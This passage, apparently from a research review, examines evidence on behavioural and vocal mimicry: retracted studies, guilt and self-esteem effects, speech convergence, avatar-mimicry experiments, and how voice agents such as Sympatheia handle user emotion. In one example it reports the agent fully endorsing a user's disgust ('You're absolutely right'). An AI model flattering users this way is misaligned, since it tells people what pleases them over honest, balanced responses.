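- The others appear to stand, in the sense that neither these notices nor Retraction Watch's reports name them. They include *Mimicry and Honesty*, the sexual-behaviour survey, the shop study, the street experiment and the 2012 paper on similarity. Guéguen (2011), in *The mimicker is a mirror of myself*, which reports that mimicry makes people more self-conscious but less socially anxious, is another.

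Standing in this sense isn't much of an endorsement. Brown told Retraction Watch that the problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers and perhaps a hundred or more. Brown's *A blast from the past* (2024) reports two sets of impossible statistics in a new paper Guéguen co-authored. The 2019 clearance isn't much of an endorsement either, since the university itself asked a journal to withdraw Guéguen's study of high heels. The *Retraction Note to Arch Sex Behav (2015) 44:2227–2235* cites serious methodological weaknesses and statistical errors.

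Without Guéguen's work, there is little evidence that mimicry increases disclosure. *Mimicry and Investigative Interviewing* describes an experiment in which 165 participants either told the truth or lied about a meeting they had attended, and an interviewer mimicked half of them. Truth-tellers gave more detail than liars, but only among participants who were mimicked. That difference might help a detective, but it doesn't establish that mimicry makes people say more, because it could also arise if mimicry made liars say less. The experiment also asked participants to describe a meeting rather than reveal anything private.

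In another interview experiment, participants ranked ten topics, such as finances, romance and mental health, by how personal they were, and later rated how willing they were to go on talking. Mirrored participants were slightly more willing to discuss personal topics than the control group, but the difference wasn't significant. Pointing out things the two people had in common worked better alone than combined with mirroring. Mimicry may still encourage disclosure, but the experiments that report a clear effect on intimate questions have the least credible data.

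### Costs to the person being mimicked

Mimicry can also make people feel worse. Muniak and Kulesza (2024), in *The Impact of Mimicry Behavior on Guilt*, expected it to relieve guilt but found that it made guilt worse. Their six experiments, with 414 students in total, began by making students feel guilty. Some had to recall something they felt guilty about. For others, the computer crashed while they were filling in a questionnaire, and they were told that their supposed mistake had destroyed 19 completed surveys. An interviewer then talked with each student about education for ten minutes, either mimicking them or not.

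| What the interviewer copied | Effect on guilt after the crash (*d*) | Effect on guilt after recalling an event (*d*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gestures and posture | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Words and tone of voice | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The average effect was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.62), although only three of the six results were significant on their own. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain it. The control condition is a bigger worry because its interviewers sat rigidly, said little more than "okay", or did both, and people may feel less guilty towards someone who treats them coldly. If mimicry itself adds guilt, copying everything should probably have had the strongest effects, but it had the weakest.

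These are among the few experiments in which the mimic copied tone of voice, and they suggest that mimicry could make people more generous by making them feel worse. Muniak and Kulesza cite earlier research in which guilt made people more willing to volunteer and donate.

Guéguen's idea that mimicry makes people honest also has direct evidence against it. In *You Want to Know the Truth?*, mimicked participants were more willing to cheat the person who had copied them, first when the mimic copied their words (49 participants) and again when the mimic copied their movements (40 participants). Both samples are small, and the result needs an outside replication, but a company shouldn't assume that a mirroring agent will get truer answers.

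Liu, Vohs and Smeesters (2011) reported that being mimicked can make people feel threatened, but *Psychological Science* retracted the paper after Erasmus University Rotterdam investigated Smeesters' work.

A 2016 study found that mimicry lowered self-esteem, but it had only 21 people per group and a p-value of .036. The newest evidence comes from a larger, preregistered test by Hipsz and colleagues with 204 people. An experimenter interviewed each person about close relationships in a ten-minute video call, copying their words for the first five minutes, the last five, all ten or not at all. Self-esteem afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged 2.77 among people copied only in the first half, 2.31 among those copied only in the second half, 2.48 among those copied throughout and 2.60 among those never copied.

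Only the difference between early and late mimicry remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .002). The averages are consistent with early mimicry adding 0.17 points, late mimicry subtracting 0.29, and mimicry throughout doing both. The negotiators who mimicked late also did badly, but timing made no difference to the restaurant tips, so this may be a coincidence. The 2016 finding didn't clearly replicate. People whom the interviewer mimicked throughout scored only 0.12 points lower than those she never mimicked, a gap that chance could easily produce, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by 3.4 to 1.

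## Does matching a person's voice have the same effect?

A confederate can easily cross her legs when a participant does, but matching a stranger's pitch and loudness is much harder. Research on voices has therefore mostly measured how much people converge without being told to. Few experiments have controlled how closely voices matched, and the best known of these matched speaking speed rather than emotion.

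### Why speakers converge and diverge

Accommodation theory holds that people converge to win approval, so those who care more about approval should converge more. Giles and colleagues cite studies by Natale in which speakers with a greater need for social approval moved further towards their partner's loudness and pause length. Power also affects who converges. In shops in Taiwan, salespeople adapted their language to customers more than customers adapted to them, and a caller to a bank may likewise be used to staff adapting to her.

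People make their speech less like another person's when they want to keep their distance. In 1977 Bourhis and Giles had a very English-sounding speaker ask people who were learning Welsh why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners answered in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral question. In a similar experiment in Belgium, about half of the Flemish students switched to Flemish after a French-accented speaker insulted their language group in English. Nearly all of them switched when the speaker used French.

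Attempts at convergence can also make speakers sound less alike, because people adapt to how they think the other person talks. In studies by Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire, pairs of speakers started out sounding alike, but then the lower-status speakers sped up to match the fast speech they expected from a superior, while the higher-status speakers slowed down.

Adapting speech to a stereotype of the listener can sound condescending. Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with elderly people in institutions, regardless of how independent they were. The more independent residents found it demeaning and irritating, though some much less able residents found it nurturing. Giles and colleagues also mention native English speakers who try to adapt to Singaporeans but misjudge how they talk, which could easily come across as mockery. A voice agent that misreads a caller's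 emotion runs a similar risk, because it will match a feeling the caller doesn't have.

### How much people converge

Researchers usually measure convergence by ear with an AXB test, in which a listener hears three recordings of the same word. The middle one is of the person the participant was listening to. The other two are of the participant, one recorded before hearing that person and one during or after. The listener picks whichever of the two sounds more like the middle one.

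*Perceptual assessment of phonetic convergence between speakers* (2026), a Bayesian meta-analysis, identified 68 experiments of this kind and pooled the 33 with the most consistent methods. Listeners scored 55% on average (95% credible interval 53% to 57%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would get that score if they could hear the convergence in one word out of ten and guessed on the other nine. The speaker's sex and the choice of words made very little difference.

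People converge, but so slightly that others can barely hear it. These tests concern pronunciation rather than emotion, and people may match an excited voice more closely than a vowel. Still, it would be unusual for a person to copy someone's voice closely and consistently.

Acoustic measurements of convergence often conflict with listeners' guesses and with one another. One reason is that people converge on some features and not others. Bilous and Krauss, whom Giles and colleagues cite, found that women talking to men converged on the number of words they used but diverged on laughter. Cohen Priva and Sanker (2020), in *Natural Leaders*, measured six features in a large collection of recorded conversations, including pitch, speech rate and the ratio of "uh" to "um". They found no evidence that some speakers are generally strong convergers, but they did find that some people consistently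 elicit more convergence than others.

Measurements of convergence can also be misleading. A common method compares the distance between two speakers before and after they talk, but Pellegrino and colleagues (2024), in *Forms, factors and functions of phonetic convergence*, warn that the result depends on how far apart the speakers start. If a woman happens to match her partner's speed at the first measurement, any later change, even random drift, will count as divergence. If she happens to start unusually fast and her partner is slow, drifting back to her normal speed will count as convergence. The first measurement may also not capture her normal speech, because she may already have adapted to the experimenter.

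Researchers also define matching in different ways. Two people's voices can rise and fall together while staying far apart in pitch, or stay at the same pitch without either speaker responding to the other.

### Does liking come before convergence?

Schweitzer and Lewandowski, in *Convergence of Articulation Rate in Spontaneous Speech*, recorded 46 conversations of about 25 minutes among 13 German women, who rated each other afterwards. They tested whether the speed of one woman's last long turn predicted the speed of the other's next long turn. The slope of that relationship measures how closely the women matched each other's speed.

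At a liking score of 0, the slope was −0.38, meaning that the speaker went about 0.38 syllables per second slower when a partner spoke one syllable per second faster. Each extra point of liking raised the slope by 0.047. Schweitzer and Lewandowski write that the slope becomes positive at the highest score of 8, but this depends on their rounding 0.047 up to 0.05. Without the rounding, the slope at that score is −0.008, and a second version of their model gives 0.006. The women who liked their partners most therefore didn't diverge from their partners' speed, but they hardly matched it either.

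Other studies find that convergence accompanies good conversations. *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (2026) reports such a correlation in a large set of Zoom calls. In counselling sessions analysed in *CUEMPATHY* (2024), observers rated therapists as more empathetic when their loudness was closer to the client's. The correlation between the loudness gap and the rating was −0.17, so the gap accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. An attentive therapist might both match a client's loudness and ask better questions, and the questions might have impressed the observers instead.

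There is good evidence that liking causes convergence. Cohen Priva and Sanker cite two experiments, including the Welsh study, that manipulated participants' opinions of a speaker. In both, a better opinion led to more convergence. That effect alone could produce the correlation in the German conversations, even if matching someone's speed did nothing to make them like you.

### Buller and Aune's experiments

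David Buller and Kelly Aune did control the match. Their research began with a puzzling result that Hall reported in 1980. People who were good at reading voices were more likely to comply with a request made in one tone, while people who were poor at it were more likely to comply with a request made in another. Buller had tried to explain this result in his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity in a Persuasive Interaction*.

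Buller and Aune (1988), in *The Effects of Vocalics and Nonverbal Sensitivity on Compliance*, tested whether accommodation could account for this. According to Giles and colleagues, when a man spoke to slow and fast talkers at their own speed, they felt he was closer to them and more intimate, and they were more likely to agree when he asked them to volunteer their help. The effect held for slow talkers as well as fast ones, so the persuasiveness of fast speech can't fully explain it.

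Their more thorough 1992 follow-up, *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance*, used nine speech rates to find out which speeds people preferred, and four versions of a request for help that ranged from unacceptably slow to unacceptably fast. People again rated a speaker whose speed was similar to theirs as more intimate, more sociable and closer. But similarity was not directly related to whether people complied with the request.

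Buller and Aune did find an indirect link, since people who felt closer to the speaker complied more. Matching may have raised closeness a little, and closeness may have raised compliance a little, as in the chain of small effects calculated earlier. But the experimenters varied the speed of the request, not how close people felt, so the link may instead have arisen because friendly people both rate strangers as close and agree to help them. Both experiments found that matching someone's speed makes a speaker seem closer, but its effect on compliance remains uncertain.

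Speaking speed is also only a rough guide to emotion. A person who always talks fast may be calm, and matching their usual speed is different from speeding up because a caller has become upset.

### Catching a mood from a voice

A voice can change a listener's mood without matching the listener's own voice. In "Mood Contagion", Neumann and Strack (2000) told participants to expect a comprehension test and played them an emotionally neutral speech on a philosophical topic. The speaker sounded either slightly happy or slightly sad, and listeners' moods shifted in the same direction. Participants who had to repeat the speech aloud also imitated the emotion in the speaker's voice without being asked. Neumann and Strack concluded that people catch moods automatically, by copying what they hear.

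Later evidence for the copying step is weak. *Mimicry of ingroup and outgroup emotional expressions* describes a failed attempt to replicate an earlier study of emotional mimicry. Participants did not mimic anger, fear or sadness, whether they saw faces or heard emotional sounds. They mimicked happiness, but only when they saw it. The paper suggests that the replication most likely failed because each participant went through every condition. Smiles may be more contagious than other expressions in voices as well as faces. *Emotional contagion to vocal smile revealed by combined pupil reactivity* reports signs of contagion in listeners' pupils and facial muscles when a digital filter added a smile to recorded voices.

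*Do empathic people respond differently to emotional voices?* (Hanel and Paulmann, 2025) is the closest recent work to a replication of the mood effect. Hanel and Paulmann ran three experiments, two of them preregistered, with more than 800 people in total, according to the University of Essex's *Empathy makes people more sensitive to tone of voice* (2025). An angry voice reduced listeners' positive feelings, self-esteem and intention to disclose information compared with a happy one, and Hanel and Paulmann call these effects very large.

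It is less clear that the listeners caught the speaker's anger. Hanel and Paulmann attribute the effects to discomfort, the effort of dealing with the speaker and a sense that the speaker had broken a social norm. These are reactions to an angry person, whereas catching the anger would mean feeling angry too.

The study's design may also partly explain the size of the effects. *Supplemental Materials of “The impact of emotional prosody on self-reported well-being”* reports identical correlations between participants' age, gender and politics for the two voices, so the same people must have heard both. Hearing a happy voice and an angry one in the same session makes the contrast easy to notice, and participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

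The supplement also reports that in the last experiment, four people coded how much participants disclosed, as a check on how much participants said they would. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.23 for the happy voice and 0.17 for the angry one), so people's stated willingness to confide in a voice is a poor guide to how much they will tell it.

In the same experiment, participants who readily share other people's feelings tended to feel better than average after the happy voice (a correlation of 0.22) and worse after the angry one (−0.32). If an agent answered angry callers angrily, the most empathetic callers would probably feel worst.

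### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have varied only whether a speaker's emotional tone matches the listener's and then measured liking, compliance or disclosure. Hanel and Paulmann's participants heard the same two voices whatever their mood. The guilt experiments described earlier copied words as well as tone of voice, and the study with travel directions copied the face, voice and posture together. *A Markov Chain Analysis of Emotional Exchange in Voice-to-Voice Communication* comes closer to the setting of a voice agent, since its researchers listened live to 967 call-centre conversations and logged 8,747 sequences of emotional displays. But they did not assign anyone to match or not match the other speaker's emotions.

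To isolate matching, a researcher would have to make some callers angry and others cheerful, and then give each caller an angry or a cheerful voice at random. Suppose the callers rated the voices like this:

| Hypothetical ratings (1 to 7) | Cheerful voice | Angry voice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheerful callers | 6 | 3 |
| Angry callers | 5 | 4 |

Matching has an effect, because the angry voice scores three points lower than the cheerful voice among cheerful callers but only one point lower among angry callers. Angry callers still prefer the cheerful voice, so mirroring their anger would be a mistake. A useful experiment would also include a calm, sympathetic voice, which might score higher than both.

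The experiment closest to this one used faces. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) had 31 single people go on four-minute video dates and secretly altered their smiles as they talked. The software strengthened both smiles, weakened both, or strengthened one and weakened the other. Participants felt most attracted to each other when both smiles were strengthened (*d* above 0.55 compared with mismatched dates). They also rated conversations with two weakened smiles as better than conversations with mismatched smiles, which suggests that more smiling doesn't fully explain the effect.

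However, participants saw only their partner's altered face, never their own. A woman whose smile the software had strengthened wasn't actually smiling more, so the software did not make her partner's smile match hers. Any effect that altering her image had on her must have come through her partner's behaviour. Dates with two strengthened smiles were also less synchronised than those with two weakened ones, which does not fit well with the idea that synchronised movement is what attracts people.

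Arias-Sarah and colleagues released their software for free, and they point out that similar tools can alter voices in real time. A researcher could therefore change the emotion in a voice during a live conversation without training a confederate to do it.

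## Do people respond to mimicry by a virtual character?

Software can also mimic people by making an avatar (a computer-animated character) copy the movements of the person facing it. This removes several weaknesses of experiments with human mimics. The avatar copies every movement after a fixed delay, the experimenter's expectations can't affect its behavior, and it can speak, blink and smile in the same way whether or not it is copying. In the control condition, it can replay another person's recorded movements, so it moves as naturally as it does when mimicking.

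The replayed movements are unrelated to what the participant is doing, so this comparison still can't separate the effect of copying the participant from the effect of reacting to them in any way.

### A talking head that copies yours

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) reports the best-known result. According to *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005), 69 students wore virtual reality helmets and listened to a digital head and shoulders talk for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of them, the head repeated their own head movements four seconds later, while for the others it repeated the previous student's movements. The students knew that the speaker was a computer program, but those it copied found it more persuasive and rated its character more favourably.

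Bailenson and Yee (2007) later summarized the experiment in *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, adding that students who were mimicked were more likely to agree with the argument. The evidence on liking is less direct. Hale and Hamilton point out in their review that likability was only one part of a composite scale and that its weight is unclear.

The copied students also kept the speaker in view throughout, on average, while the others sometimes turned their heads far enough to lose sight of it, according to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005). The copied students may have agreed more because they paid more attention, or because the control avatar seemed ruder. The control avatar replayed the previous student's movements, so if that student had looked away, it presumably looked away too while speaking.

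A bigger concern is that Bailenson and Yee excluded the eight students who noticed the copying from their analysis. Only copied students could notice it, so the copied group presumably lost eight of its roughly 35 members and the control group lost none. If the eight were unusually attentive or sceptical, removing them would have made the copied group look easier to persuade. The 2007 summary says that almost none of the participants detected the copying, which is hard to reconcile with nearly a quarter of the copied group noticing it.

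The 2007 paper also reports an experiment in which ninety students, in same-sex pairs, each shook a motorised joystick that was supposed to reproduce their partner's handshake. One member of each pair got their own handshake back instead. The pairs then negotiated an apartment lease for ten minutes and rated each other. Men who got their own handshake back liked their partners more than women who did, but Bailenson and Yee don't list an overall increase in liking among their three significant findings.

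### Two characters and two games

Verberne, Ham and colleagues (2013), in *Trusting digital chameleons*, tested whether people trust a virtual character more with a decision when it copies them. Participants played an investment game and a route-planning game with characters that either copied their head movements or didn't. Mimicry increased both liking and trust in the route-planning game, but neither in the investment game.

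Each game had its own character, so the difference could come from the task or the character's face. It could also be chance. Verberne and colleagues conclude that mimicry could be a useful way to persuade users to trust a virtual agent, but one success in two attempts is weak support. Their later study, which combined mimicry with similarity in goals and appearance, again produced inconsistent effects across measures of trust.

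### A stricter test

The most careful work is *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016). Participants sat at a desk facing a screen where a life-sized avatar appeared to sit across from them. The two took turns describing photographs, much as in the original chameleon experiments. Sensors on the participant's forehead and back tracked their head and torso.

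In Study 1, each of 50 people met two avatars, Anna and Becky. One mirrored the participant's movements after a delay of one or three seconds. The other replayed a recording of one pilot participant's movements. Hale and Hamilton used the same recording for everybody so that one person's odd behaviour couldn't spoil the next person's session.

People felt more rapport with the mimic (p = .02). The partial eta squared was 0.10, so mimicry accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings after excluding variation from other sources, such as some people's habit of rating everyone highly. The Bayes factor was about 3, which is weak evidence for an effect. Mimicry made no detectable difference to trust, perceived similarity, smoothness or feelings of closeness. The rapport result wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing five outcomes.

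The delay made no clear difference either. Although the gain in rapport was significant at three seconds (*d* = 0.49) and not at one second (*d* = 0.36), the two effects were similar in size.

Study 2 was preregistered. Forty people of European or East Asian background each met four avatars, two of European and two of East Asian appearance, and one of each pair copied them with a three-second delay. Participants rated how much they liked and trusted each avatar and how much rapport they felt. They then walked through a virtual maze where they could approach the avatars for advice and choose whether to follow it. Mimicry had no significant effect on any of these measures. Nor did it have more effect when the avatar seemed to share the participant's background, and the Bayes factors favoured no such difference by at least 5 to 1. This counts against the suggestion that mimicry helps mainly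 within one's own group.

The evidence that mimicry itself had no effect is weaker. The Bayes factor favoured no effect on rapport by 3.74 to 1, but for at least one other measure it was only about 1.6 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way. Trust was slightly higher for the characters that mimicked.

Hale and Hamilton calculated that 40 people would give them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Study 1. This seems much too high. Study 1 reached a p-value of .02 with 50 people, so an identical experiment with 40 would detect a true effect of that size only a little over half the time. Having each person meet two avatars of each kind makes the ratings less noisy, but that would raise the chance to perhaps 85% at best. If the true effect is smaller than Study 1's estimate, as is likely for a barely significant result, Study 2 could easily have missed it.

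The two Bayes factors for rapport nearly cancel out if taken at face value. Hale and Hamilton trust Study 2 more because they had fixed its analysis in advance, and they conclude that the first result may have been a false positive. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a small real effect on rapport would also fit both studies. An effect as large as some experiments with human mimics report is much harder to reconcile with them.

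These avatars may have been unconvincing. They didn't nod and had few facial expressions, although participants rated their sense of being with another person at about 4.5 out of 7, similar to the level in more immersive systems. Human mimics may also smile more or seem more interested while they copy, and the avatars may have failed because they lacked that friendliness.

Copying more of the body doesn't clearly help. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent* reports an experiment on people with and without schizophrenia. Both groups moved their arms more when the agent copied them, and reported feeling more comfortable on one of three questions (+1.55 with mimicry, +1.08 without). Mimicry had no significant overall effect on their willingness to interact with the agent again.

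### Copying in the wrong direction

A mimic sitting opposite you can copy you in two ways. If you turn your head to your left, it can turn its head to its right, as your reflection would (mirror-wise copying), or to its own left (anatomical copying). Both react to the same movement at the same moment, so comparing them shows whether the form of the reaction matters.

An experiment with 117 Dutch speakers from the Radboud University community compared a virtual character that copied people's head movements with one that didn't. In a virtual supermarket, the character, VIRTUO, spent 10 to 15 minutes asking each participant about bananas, ketchup and other groceries, supposedly to learn about the human world. After a two-second delay, he copied head movements mirror-wise for 40 people and anatomically for 39. For the other 38, he replayed the previous participant's movements. Participants then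 rated how much they liked him and how friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent he was.

People rated VIRTUO lower when he copied them anatomically than when he copied them mirror-wise (p = .005) or didn't copy them at all (p = .04). The experimenters called this a reverse chameleon effect. The first difference is fairly convincing. Only the second would show that copying can backfire, and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for three comparisons.

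The usual benefit of mimicry didn't clearly appear. Mirror-wise copying scored better than no copying on all five questions, but the difference wasn't significant in the planned analysis (p = .20). The experimenters then tried other analyses, one of which gave p = .025. That analysis appears to treat the five questions as independent evidence, though the same people answered all of them. Even if the questions were independent, an exact test would give p of about .06.

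The experimenters suggest two explanations for the effect of direction. People may find mirror-wise copying easier to process because they see it more often. Or it may signal readiness to cooperate, since two people facing each other have to move in the same direction to reach for the same object. But Hale and Hamilton cite an earlier study in which the spatial form of the copying affected whether people noticed it but not how they judged the mimic, so the finding needs replication. The finding also has no obvious counterpart in speech, because vocal changes such as speaking louder have no left or right direction.

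### Who notices?

People sometimes fail to recognise their own movements. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) gave pairs of people a simplified Turing test in which they had to tell each other from a computer by a single kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they picked out the human significantly less often than chance would predict, which means they tended to mistake the computer for the other person.

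In a second experiment, people noticed mirror-wise copying of their head movements more often than anatomical copying or copying that turned the head around a different axis. So the kind of copying that VIRTUO's partners liked best may also be the easiest to notice.

Detection rates differ a great deal between experiments:

| Experiment | Delay | People copied | People who noticed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
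| Bailenson and Yee | 4 seconds | about 35 | 8 |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 1 | 1 second | 36 | 11 |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 1 | 3 seconds | 26 | 1 |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 2 | 3 seconds | 48 | 8 |
| VIRTUO | 2 seconds | 79 | 0 |

In Study 1, people noticed the mimicry significantly more often when it was delayed by one second than by three (p < .01). But the delay explains little of the difference between experiments. With the same three-second delay, 4% of people noticed in one study and 17% in the next, where they met two mimics instead of one. The way people were questioned probably matters too, since Hale and Hamilton asked a series of written and spoken questions, while VIRTUO's partners answered one question about his head movements.

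Hale and Hamilton excluded every participant who noticed the mimicry. Excluding such people may have unbalanced the comparison in the 2005 experiment, but it didn't here because each participant met both kinds of avatar. Too few people noticed the mimicry for Hale and Hamilton to analyse those people's reactions separately.

### Matching words and matching faces

A character can also match how a person talks. In *Insights From a Study on Subtle Mimicry in Human-Agent Interaction* (Ungruh, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023), 48 people read formal or informal questions from a script to an agent that answered formally or informally. Half of them saw an animated face, and the other half heard only a voice.

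Ungruh and colleagues found that 30 of 48 people preferred an agent whose style matched their script, while 18 preferred a mismatch. The researchers count this as support for matching, but if people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in nine. Matching had no significant effect on rapport. On a seven-point scale, rapport was 0.15 points higher with matching when people heard only the voice, and 0.08 points lower when they saw the face. The test was also somewhat artificial, because only three of the 48 described their own way of speaking as formal, so an agent that matched the formal script usually didn't match the person reading it.

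Ungruh and colleagues also cite a study in which an agent copied facial expressions, which is closer to affective mirroring than copying head turns. The study found no effect on rapport.

The most recent experiment combines mimicry with a modern language model. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people talk to an AI counsellor in virtual reality about moderately personal questions. Each person had four short conversations. In two of them, the model was instructed to acknowledge feelings, reflect back what the person had said and offer light reassurance. In the other two, it was instructed to use neutral, professional language. In only one conversation of each pair, the counsellor also copied the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching after a delay of about two to four seconds.

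| Counsellor | Average empathy rating | Average humanness rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral wording, no copying | 42.00 | 6.95 |
| Neutral wording, copying | 46.75 | 8.40 |
| Attuned wording, no copying | 50.90 | 7.60 |
| Attuned wording, copying | 51.70 | 8.85 |

Attuned wording raised perceived empathy by about seven points on average (p = .013). Copying raised it by less than three, which chance could easily explain (p = .27). Copying may have made the counsellor seem more human, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = .052). Wording had no detectable effect on how human the counsellor seemed.

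Even the marginal result for humanness may have little to do with copying. When the counsellor wasn't copying, it played a neutral idle animation. One of the three humanness questions asked whether its movement seemed mechanical or biological, so a counsellor that moved more might score higher whether or not it was copying anyone. This is the same still-confederate problem, and the experiment could have avoided it by using software to replay someone else's smiles and head tilts when the counsellor wasn't copying.

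The result for wording also has a weakness, because Gomez and colleagues didn't match the length of the replies. The attuned replies may have been longer and more detailed, and people may have rated the counsellor as more empathetic partly because it said more.

Gomez and colleagues also found that women who experienced more copying gave higher ratings for empathy (a correlation of 0.53) and humanness (0.62). But these correlations come from 16 conversations with eight women, and the counsellor could copy a smile only if the woman smiled. Someone who is enjoying a conversation will probably smile more and rate it more highly, even if the copying has no effect. Smiling and liking can go together even when the character doesn't copy anyone. In an experiment reported in *Smile mimicry smoothens human-virtual human interactions* (Fasya, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2023), virtual humans smiled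 at set moments while telling a story, and returning their smiles was associated with liking and trusting them more.

The counsellor also copied only the face and body. It worked from a transcript of what each person said, so it could respond to sadness in their words but not in their voice.

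## How do voice agents match a user's emotion, and how closely?

Unlike that counsellor, some voice agents process the sound of the user's voice instead of relying on a transcript, but they don't necessarily match the user's emotion.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

The older design is a pipeline, also called a cascade, which handles each turn in three steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns what the caller says into text.
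2. A language model reads the text and writes a reply.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

The first step passes on the caller's words but not the tone. If the woman whose rent has gone missing says "It left my account on Monday", the language model gets the same six words whether she is sobbing or bored.

To restore some of the speaker's tone, the virtual-reality agent in *Reading the Mood Behind Words* used an emotion recogniser that labelled each utterance happy, sad, angry or neutral. The system put the label, such as "[Angry]", before the transcript it gave to the language model. The model wrote more sympathetic replies with the label than without it. The agent's voice had the same characteristics in both cases, so any matching was in the wording, not the prosody.

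The recogniser correctly labelled 92.2% of happy utterances and 95.4% of sad ones, but only 19.3% of angry ones, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. The researchers suggest that the recogniser, which was trained on English speech, misclassified the way their Korean participants express anger. A single label also discards intensity, so the language model receives the same label for a mildly annoyed caller and an enraged one. Running the models one after another took about three seconds per reply, a long delay for a phone call.

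A speech-to-speech model instead converts the user's speech into tokens (short codes that each stand for a fraction of a second of sound), generates tokens for a spoken reply, and decodes those into audio. The tokens preserve some of the user's tone, and the model can vary its own tone as it speaks. But the design doesn't guarantee either, so a speech-to-speech model can still behave much like a pipeline.

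### How Sympatheia represents emotion

*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that handles emotion in an unusually explicit way. It builds on GLM-4-Voice, an existing speech-to-speech model that encodes speech at 12.5 tokens per second. Besides the user's speech, the system can take in two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the user's valence and one for their arousal. It writes these numbers into the model's instructions, and the model generates its spoken reply from both the numbers and the speech.

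For training, Dindar and colleagues chose 12 emotions and gave each a fixed position, or anchor, on the two scales. For example, angry is at (−0.85, 0.85), anxious at (−0.40, 0.65) and neutral at (0, 0). They chose the exact values by judgement and don't present them as psychological facts.

The pair usually comes from a separate classifier, such as one that reads the user's face through a webcam. It gives a probability for each emotion, and the system averages the anchors using those probabilities as weights:

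$$\hat{z} = \sum_k p_k\,\mu_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of emotion $k$ and $\mu_k$ is its anchor. Suppose the classifier thinks a face is 60% likely to be angry, 30% likely to be anxious and 10% likely to be neutral. Then

$$\text{valence} = 0.6(-0.85) + 0.3(-0.40) + 0.1(0) = -0.63$$

$$\text{arousal} = 0.6(0.85) + 0.3(0.65) + 0.1(0) = 0.705$$

The model is told that the user is at (−0.63, 0.705), between angry and anxious.

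This averaging seems to make uncertainty look like mild emotion, although Dindar and colleagues write that it preserves uncertainty. A face that is equally likely to be angry or neutral gets (−0.425, 0.425), the same as a face that is certainly angry but at half the intensity. If the classifier gives happy and angry equal probability, the average is (0, 0.60), and the nearest anchor is "surprised" rather than either of those emotions.

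The formula applies only to evidence from outside the voice, such as a face, a heart sensor or a written description of how the user feels. When Sympatheia has only the voice, it omits the pair and the model uses the speech tokens. To prepare the model for this, Dindar and colleagues left the pair out of a third of the non-neutral training examples.

### Supportive replies instead of mirrored ones

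Knowing a user's emotion doesn't settle what to do about it. Sympatheia learned that from about 18,000 synthetic exchanges, for which a language model wrote the text and a synthesiser supplied the voices. Dindar and colleagues wanted psychologically supportive replies "rather than simple emotion mirroring", and they specified a delivery for each emotion:

| User's emotion | Delivery of the reply |
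|---|---|
| Excited | Upbeat, bright, lively |
| Happy | Cheerful, warm, upbeat |
| Tired | Low energy, slow, gentle |
| Sad | Warm, gentle, reassuring |
| Anxious | Soft, soothing, steady |
| Frustrated | Calm, patient, steady |
| Angry | Calm, firm, controlled |

Sympatheia mirrors excited, happy and tired users but tries to calm anxious, frustrated and angry ones. How closely it matches a user therefore depends on the emotion. Its arousal should rise as a user gets more excited, but stay level or even fall as a user gets angrier.

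The wording is less restrained than the delivery. When a test user was disgusted that people dump unwanted pets on others, the model replied, "You're absolutely right to find that revolting", and added that the disgust was totally justified. The delivery specified for disgust is calm and slightly distanced, but the wording fully endorses the user's reaction. Measuring only pitch and loudness would miss this endorsement.

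The training changed how the model speaks. The correlation between the arousal of the user's stated emotion and the average pitch of the reply was 0.40, compared with 0.12 for the original GLM-4-Voice. Since the training called for calm replies to angry users, the increase presumably comes mostly from livelier replies to excited users and quieter ones to tired or relaxed users. Twenty people rated how well replies suited a stated emotion, and gave Sympatheia 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for Qwen3-Omni, the next best of seven systems.

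It is harder to tell how well Sympatheia detects emotion from voice alone. With emotional speech and no added numbers, an automatic judge gave it 4.74 out of 5, against 4.69 for Qwen3-Omni and 3.80 for GLM-4-Voice. But the users in this test also expressed their emotions in words. One says a city is confusing and asks what the point of coming was, and a system could recognise that frustration from a transcript. The judge was also Qwen3-Omni, and models from the same family produced the training data, so it may have given higher scores to responses in their style.

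Dindar and colleagues also tested a pipeline in which Qwen3-Omni wrote each reply and described how to say it, and a separate synthesiser followed that description. When users spoke neutrally and the system was told their emotion, the pipeline scored 3.13, compared with 2.59 when Qwen3-Omni produced the speech itself. A synthesiser with good directions can evidently be as expressive as a speech-to-speech model. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, also ranks a pipeline narrowly first for understanding emotion, with 3.36 against 3.34 for OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime-2.

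### Where mirroring comes from

The most direct way to get an agent to mirror people is to program or instruct it to. Engineers were doing this before today's language models existed. *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (2026) cites a 2016 method by Levitan and colleagues for making a conversational avatar entrain to its user's prosody. In such a system, designers can measure the user's loudness or speed and move the synthesiser's setting part of the way towards it, so they choose the matching slope themselves.

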